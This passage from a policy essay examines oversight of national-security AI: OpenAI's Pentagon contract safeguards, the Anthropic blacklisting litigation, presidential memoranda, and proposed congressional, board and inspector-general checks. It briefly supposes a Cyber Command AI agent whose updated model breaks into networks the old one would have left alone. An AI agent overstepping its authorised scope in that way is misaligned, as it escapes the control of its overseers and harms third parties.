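Even if the text were fixed, its interpretation could still change, as the secret reading of "relevant" showed. So this reply depends on public overseers to decide what the law means and to notice when an agency breaks it, which they are poorly placed to do for commercial data. No independent court has ruled on purchases of this data, according to Laperruque, and the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking they satisfy the Fourth Amendment. PCLOB, the privacy board, can no longer issue critical new oversight reports, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026).

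In its other replies, OpenAI gives itself a role in oversight. It provides the models only through the cloud, so it can keep running its own safeguards. These include classifiers, programs that detect prohibited uses, which OpenAI says it can update. Company engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will also work on the project. OpenAI says the arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its prohibitions.

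If the agreement works as described, OpenAI will see more of the Pentagon's daily use than the FISA court sees of the surveillance it approves, and will not have to wait for the government to report a violation. Anthropic had nothing comparable. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits were only contractual and that the company could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery.

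A classifier may struggle to recognize unlawful surveillance. A request to summarize a phone's movements looks much the same whether the owner lives in Istanbul or Ohio, and the prompt may not reveal where the data came from or why the agency wants it. Employees with clearances may understand more, but they cannot tell the public what they see, just as Senator Wyden could not. They would also be monitoring a department with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff, and their employer earns money from the contract.

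Outsiders cannot judge how well these limits work, because OpenAI released only excerpts of the agreement. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept, "There is nothing OpenAI can do to clarify this except release the contract." Mulligan told one critic that she had no obligation to share the language. The intelligence committees could demand to see it, but OpenAI's staff are unelected and have no duty to report to Congress.

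### What happened to the company that refused

An overseer also needs to be able to refuse, and the Anthropic litigation shows how serious the consequences of refusing can be. Hegseth had designated the company under two laws. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them, a statute about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, and she blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

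On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, under a broader 2018 law, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

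On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed several panels that sided with the executive.

Neither ruling settles whether the surveillance Anthropic feared is legal. Even Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. A company's limits therefore last only as long as the government wants its product enough to accept them. The government may sometimes want it that much. Judge Lin's order cites news reports that the NSA began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model around April, weeks after the blacklisting.

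### The executive branch's own rules

The executive branch has also set rules for national security AI that do not depend on any supplier. President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 and its companion framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights. Agencies had to compile yearly inventories of their high-impact AI uses, and their oversight officials had to report annually. These rules went further than OpenAI's published terms because they covered the NSA and restricted how agencies used data as well as how they obtained it. But the executive branch was enforcing the rules on itself, and a president could withdraw them without Congress's approval.

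On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes certain Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The 2024 bans, inventories and reports are therefore an unreliable backstop for the contract. IANS's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026) quotes the memorandum's aim of keeping AI "steerable" and "controllable", with accountability through the constitutional chain of command, which is headed by the president.

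The new memorandum may also weaken OpenAI's ability to oversee the Pentagon's use of its models. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memorandum bars companies from disabling models that agencies have deployed. *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* (Chen, 2026) reports that companies also need prior approval to alter models in military use. OpenAI defends its agreement partly by citing its freedom to update its classifiers and to end the agreement if the Pentagon breaks the terms. If officials treat a classifier update as a change to the model, OpenAI will need permission from the department it is supposed to check.

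## Proposals to extend the model to classified AI

OpenAI's agreement and the president's memorandum both leave the executive branch largely to check itself. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former National Security Council lawyer, wants Congress to do more of the checking. She calls the problem a "double black box". Outsiders cannot see into national security work, and even the programmers of many AI systems often cannot tell why a system reached a particular result. When an agency uses such a system in secret, overseers cannot see the decision, and the officials who made it may not fully understand it.

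In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks explains how AI makes the old problems of oversight worse. A lawyer who asks whether an operation was legal must also ask whether the AI tool behind it complied with the law. A committee looking for the person responsible for a mistake may find a commander who trusted the software and a programmer who never saw the operation. Faiza Patel (2025) draws out more examples in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, her review of Deeks's book for the website Lawfare. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn that AI helped write an important intelligence report, so they may not know there is anything to investigate.

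Intelligence overseers have dealt with opaque software before, such as the NSA's phone-records system. Engineers could eventually find and fix the faulty part of that system, but a large AI model may have no such part. Overseers can still learn a lot without understanding a model's internals, such as what data it received, what it was allowed to do and how often it failed in tests, but only if someone tells them.

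### A presidential signature for high-risk AI

Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposed a statute modeled on the law that requires presidents to sign off on covert actions and report them. She wants to make the president personally responsible for the riskiest AI tools, so that senior officials and lawyers debate them before anyone uses them.

The statute would cover AI tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life, as well as tools that could foreseeably seriously damage American diplomatic or military relations if their existence or use leaked. Deeks's examples include tools that could start an armed conflict or use force on their own, and tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people.

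This test would miss a lot of surveillance. A system that matches millions of Americans' phones to their names would not kill anyone, and a leak would cause a scandal mostly in the United States. The system would probably fall outside the statute unless its results led directly to arrests. The plan would therefore do little about the use of AI that most worried critics of OpenAI's contract. Congress would have to expand the list of covered tools to address surveillance, which Deeks notes it could do.

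Before an agency used a covered tool, the president would sign an "AI Determination" that does five things:

1. It briefly describes the tool.
2. It determines that using the tool is necessary to promote national security.
3. It names the agency or agencies that may use it.
4. It assesses that the use would not violate the Constitution or US law.
5. It concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks.

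The president would notify certain congressional committees soon after signing. The covert action statute normally requires notice before the action starts, but under Deeks's outline the tool could already be running when the committees are notified. After that, the president would keep them "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures and significant changes in how an agency uses the tool. Deeks also suggests banning uses that are likely to influence American politics or public opinion, which would limit the government's use of deepfakes.

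If presidential approval proved too slow, Cabinet-level officials could approve tools for their own agencies instead. That might be unavoidable for a department with dozens of covered tools. It would also weaken the check, because a defense secretary who wanted a tool could approve it without hearing from the State Department.

### How the statute would handle a cyber agent

Suppose US Cyber Command, which runs the military's hacking operations, has an AI agent (software that plans and carries out tasks by itself). The agent finds and disables servers that foreign hackers are using, without a person approving each step. Many of the servers are in allied countries, where the hackers rent space.

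Existing law requires reports to Congress on some offensive cyber operations, and Deeks's statute would apply only to uses that those laws do not cover. Government lawyers would first have to decide whether a report on an operation also covers the decision to let software choose the operations. If it does not, the agent meets Deeks's test, because an ally would be furious to discover American software breaking into computers on its territory. The agent may also endanger lives if one of the servers runs a hospital's systems.

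Deeks expects her statute to lead to a review by lawyers from several departments, as happens with covert action. State Department lawyers might ask which countries are off limits, and Justice Department lawyers might ask whether the agent could enter computers in the United States. The president then signs a determination that names Cyber Command, so it would not cover use by the CIA. The armed services committees receive notice, and they should also be told later if the agent shuts down a Dutch shipping company by mistake, which would be a significant failure, or if Cyber Command uses the agent against an enemy's power grid, which would be a significant change in use.

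If the supplier replaces the model inside the agent with a more capable one for the same mission, Deeks's proposal, read literally, requires nothing, because the use has not changed. Yet the new model might break into a neighboring network that the old one would have left alone. Treating every new model as a new tool would solve this in principle, but suppliers update models often, and a president who had to sign for each update would soon stop reading them. Tying the duty to what the agent can do would make more sense. The determination could list the actions the agent may take and its error rate in testing, and an update that exceeded either would need a new signature.

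### Whether Congress could use what it learned

Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's national security program, thinks reports to Congress would be an improvement, but she doubts that the covert action model fits AI. Notice rules are written for separate, identifiable actions, while an AI system that supports battlefield commanders may run all day in the background. Congress would have to specify which decisions or incidents it wants to hear about. Patel also asks what members would need to see, such as the data, an inventory of results or simulations, and whether they or their staff could evaluate it.

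Deeks's design partly avoids the problem of continuous operation because the president approves a tool rather than each of its actions. The cyber agent needs only one determination, no matter how many servers it disables. Patel's objection is stronger against the reports that follow. A failure that takes down a hospital's computers is easy to recognize as significant, but it is much harder to judge a targeting system that is slightly wrong many times a day. An agency that decides for itself what is significant has a strong incentive to report little. Congress could set numerical thresholds, but choosing sensible ones requires expertise that Patel suspects Congress lacks.

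To address the lack of expertise, Deeks proposes a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with a subcommittee on national security and a permanent staff that would act as an "in-house think tank". This seems worth doing even if the rest of her plan is not adopted, given how few staff the intelligence committees can assign to a technical subject. But the new committee would need access to classified programs, and the existing committees may not want to share it.

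Expert staff also cannot make members of Congress want to object. Patel reports that Deeks herself sees this difficulty, since both parties regard AI as essential to competing with China. Most members of the intelligence committees knew about the phone-records program and supported it.

### AI in front of the FISA court

Judges could ask some of these questions too. According to Patel, Deeks expects FISA court judges to ask about an AI system's training data, parameters and error rates when the government applies to monitor a particular person. Patel is not convinced that they would, and she suggests that Congress require the government to include this information in its applications. The court relied on the NSA's false description of the alert list for more than two years, which supports her caution.

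Even an error rate can mislead a judge. Suppose a tool scans a million foreign email accounts, 100 of which belong to spies. It flags all 100, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 10,000 accounts, so a flagged account has only about a 1% chance of belonging to a spy. A judge who knew only that the tool clears 99% of innocent people might wrongly find probable cause. The application should therefore also state how many accounts the tool scanned and how many of them the government expects to belong to spies.

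Patel sees a broader opportunity in the court's yearly review of the FISA Section 702 rules. The judges could ask whether AI may choose targets, or whether an agency must delete a model trained on messages it was supposed to delete. They could also ask whether an AI system searches Americans' messages when it reads through stored data to answer an analyst's question. The dispute over the FBI's filter involved a similar question. Patel also proposes that Congress require the government to review important opinions on AI for release.

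This route would not cover surveillance under Executive Order 12333 or data that agencies buy. It may also end in March 2027, when the current approval expires, unless Congress restores FISA Section 702.

### A privacy board for AI

Deeks also suggests an expert board, possibly modeled on PCLOB, the privacy board whose 2014 report rejected the legal justification for the phone-records program. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, an article from the Biden years, describes what such a board would need. It would cover all AI in national security systems, including those unrelated to terrorism. It could examine training data, test results and models. An official in each agency would tell it about existing and planned systems, so the board would not depend on scandals to learn about them. The board could recommend, but not order, that an agency stop using a system.

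The article acknowledges PCLOB's weaknesses. At the end of 2023 the board had 25 staff, only one identified as a technologist, and its budget that year was $12.3 million. The chair was its only full-time member. Since its creation in 2007 it had published eight reports on counterterrorism programs and four follow-up assessments. The article recommends full-time members, a much larger budget and salaries that could attract technical experts.

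None of that would have prevented PCLOB from losing its quorum in 2025. On January 21 a White House official emailed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to request their resignations within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They refused, and President Trump fired them. He also removed a third Democrat, whose term had two days left. Because another seat was already vacant, the removals left the board with one member, too few for a quorum, according to a news report reposted in FIPA's *Federal judge blocks Trump’s firing of two Democratic members*.

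LeBlanc and Felten sued, arguing that members who could lose their jobs for criticizing the executive branch could not give Congress candid advice. They won in May 2025 before Judge Reggie Walton, who had restricted the NSA's phone-records searches in 2009. He held that Congress had meant to stop presidents from firing members at will and had the power to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned* (2025).

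The victory did not restore the board. In July an opinion from the D.C. Circuit (2025) favored suspending Walton's order during the appeal, giving more weight to the president's control over his appointees than to the loss of a quorum. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* still listed the case as ongoing in January 2026. The order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) let Felten serve until January 29, 2026, at the latest, so he could not have returned after that date in any case. Later that year, Senator Wyden's office said the board still had only one member.

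An AI board built the same way could fail as quickly. Congress could at least let the remaining members and staff keep publishing reports when the board lacks a quorum. Putting the board inside Congress might be safer because the president could not fire its members, though agencies would probably be slower to share their secrets with it.

### The Senate's intelligence bill

The bill in Congress closest to Deeks's plan is S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Section 705 would require the director of national intelligence to send the intelligence committees a classified report every 180 days on "novel" uses of AI that agencies are considering for the coming year. A use is novel if the capability is missing from the agency's inventory of AI uses, if it breaks a restriction in that inventory, or if executive branch policy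 defines it as high-impact. Each report would have to cover the risks, the safeguards, and the tests already done and still needed.

This improves on Deeks's plan in two ways. The committees would receive more technical detail than a brief presidential determination contains, and they would also learn about surveillance tools that don't endanger lives. But no senior official would have to sign the decision to use a tool, and section 705 does not require reports on failures. The executive branch could also shrink the high-impact category by rewriting its own policy.

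The bill's text also does not guarantee that these reports will precede deployment, although the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes them as "in advance of" it. An agency could think of a new use the day after one report and start it before the next.

Section 705 would not cover the cyber agent, because Cyber Command is not part of the intelligence community. If the NSA ran the same agent, the committees should hear about it, but perhaps not about the later model update, since a better model doing the same job may not count as a new capability. Section 703 comes closer to addressing updates. The director would have to consider requiring notice when an AI agent's properties change in ways that could affect intelligence data, but that notice would go to the agency that controls the data, not to Congress.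 Section 703 also contains one of the bill's few firm restrictions. Outside departments could not use intelligence data in AI agents until the director had reviewed the access controls, which could take a year.

Under Section 702 of the bill (unrelated to FISA Section 702), the director would review how agencies use AI to produce intelligence that informs lethal targeting decisions. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the director would send the committees a report listing the tools, how much autonomy they have and whether a person must check their output before it is distributed. Deeks would require the president's signature before an agency used a tool that could start using force by itself. The bill instead orders the official who oversees the agencies to review, once, the tools they already use. Section 706 may be more useful after a mistake, because it would require agencies to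 label AI output in targeting intelligence with the system that produced it and a person to contact.

The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 on May 20, 2026, and sent it to the full Senate. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version on July 20. Its summary describes a large increase in funding for advanced AI models but nothing like the Senate's reports on novel uses. The House version would also write the position of chief AI officer for the intelligence community into law. The Senate bill already assigns several tasks to that officer, although Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether anyone was doing the job. Patel is also concerned that agencies expect chief AI officers both to promote AI and to make sure it is safe.

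Senator Wyden voted against the Senate bill and called it "a dramatic retreat" from congressional oversight. In *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's office praised the bill for strengthening oversight of AI. The two senators were discussing different parts of the bill. Wyden objected that it would end Senate confirmation for the top lawyers at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and that it dropped whistleblower protections the committee had backed in earlier years. His amendment to restore the protections failed by 8 votes to 9, but he welcomed a provision that stops directors from blocking whistleblowers by withholding instructions on how to contact the committees.

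Wyden filed two amendments about classified activities that troubled him. The majority ruled them late and refused to vote on them, and he says it would not even let him describe the activities to the committee. He could not recall the committee doing this before in more than 25 years as a member. His complaint still matters for AI, because reports on secret systems are of little use if members cannot discuss them.

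### Inspectors general

Inspectors general are well suited to audit classified AI because of their access, but they need the money and staff to do so. In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general warned that agencies were investing in AI without making its oversight a priority. The AI provisions of S. 4615 do not assign inspectors general any task.

The House version would give the intelligence community's inspector general the law enforcement powers that Cabinet departments' inspectors general have. Christopher Fox, the current inspector general, supports the change. According to Federal News Network, he argued that an inspector general with such powers could have been the "missing institutional safeguard" in earlier intelligence scandals, by preserving evidence and protecting whistleblowers. The powers might help an investigator seize the records of a misused AI system, but they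 would not help much with testing whether the system works, because that requires engineers.

Inspectors general face the same risk of dismissal as PCLOB's members. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the advance notice the law requires.
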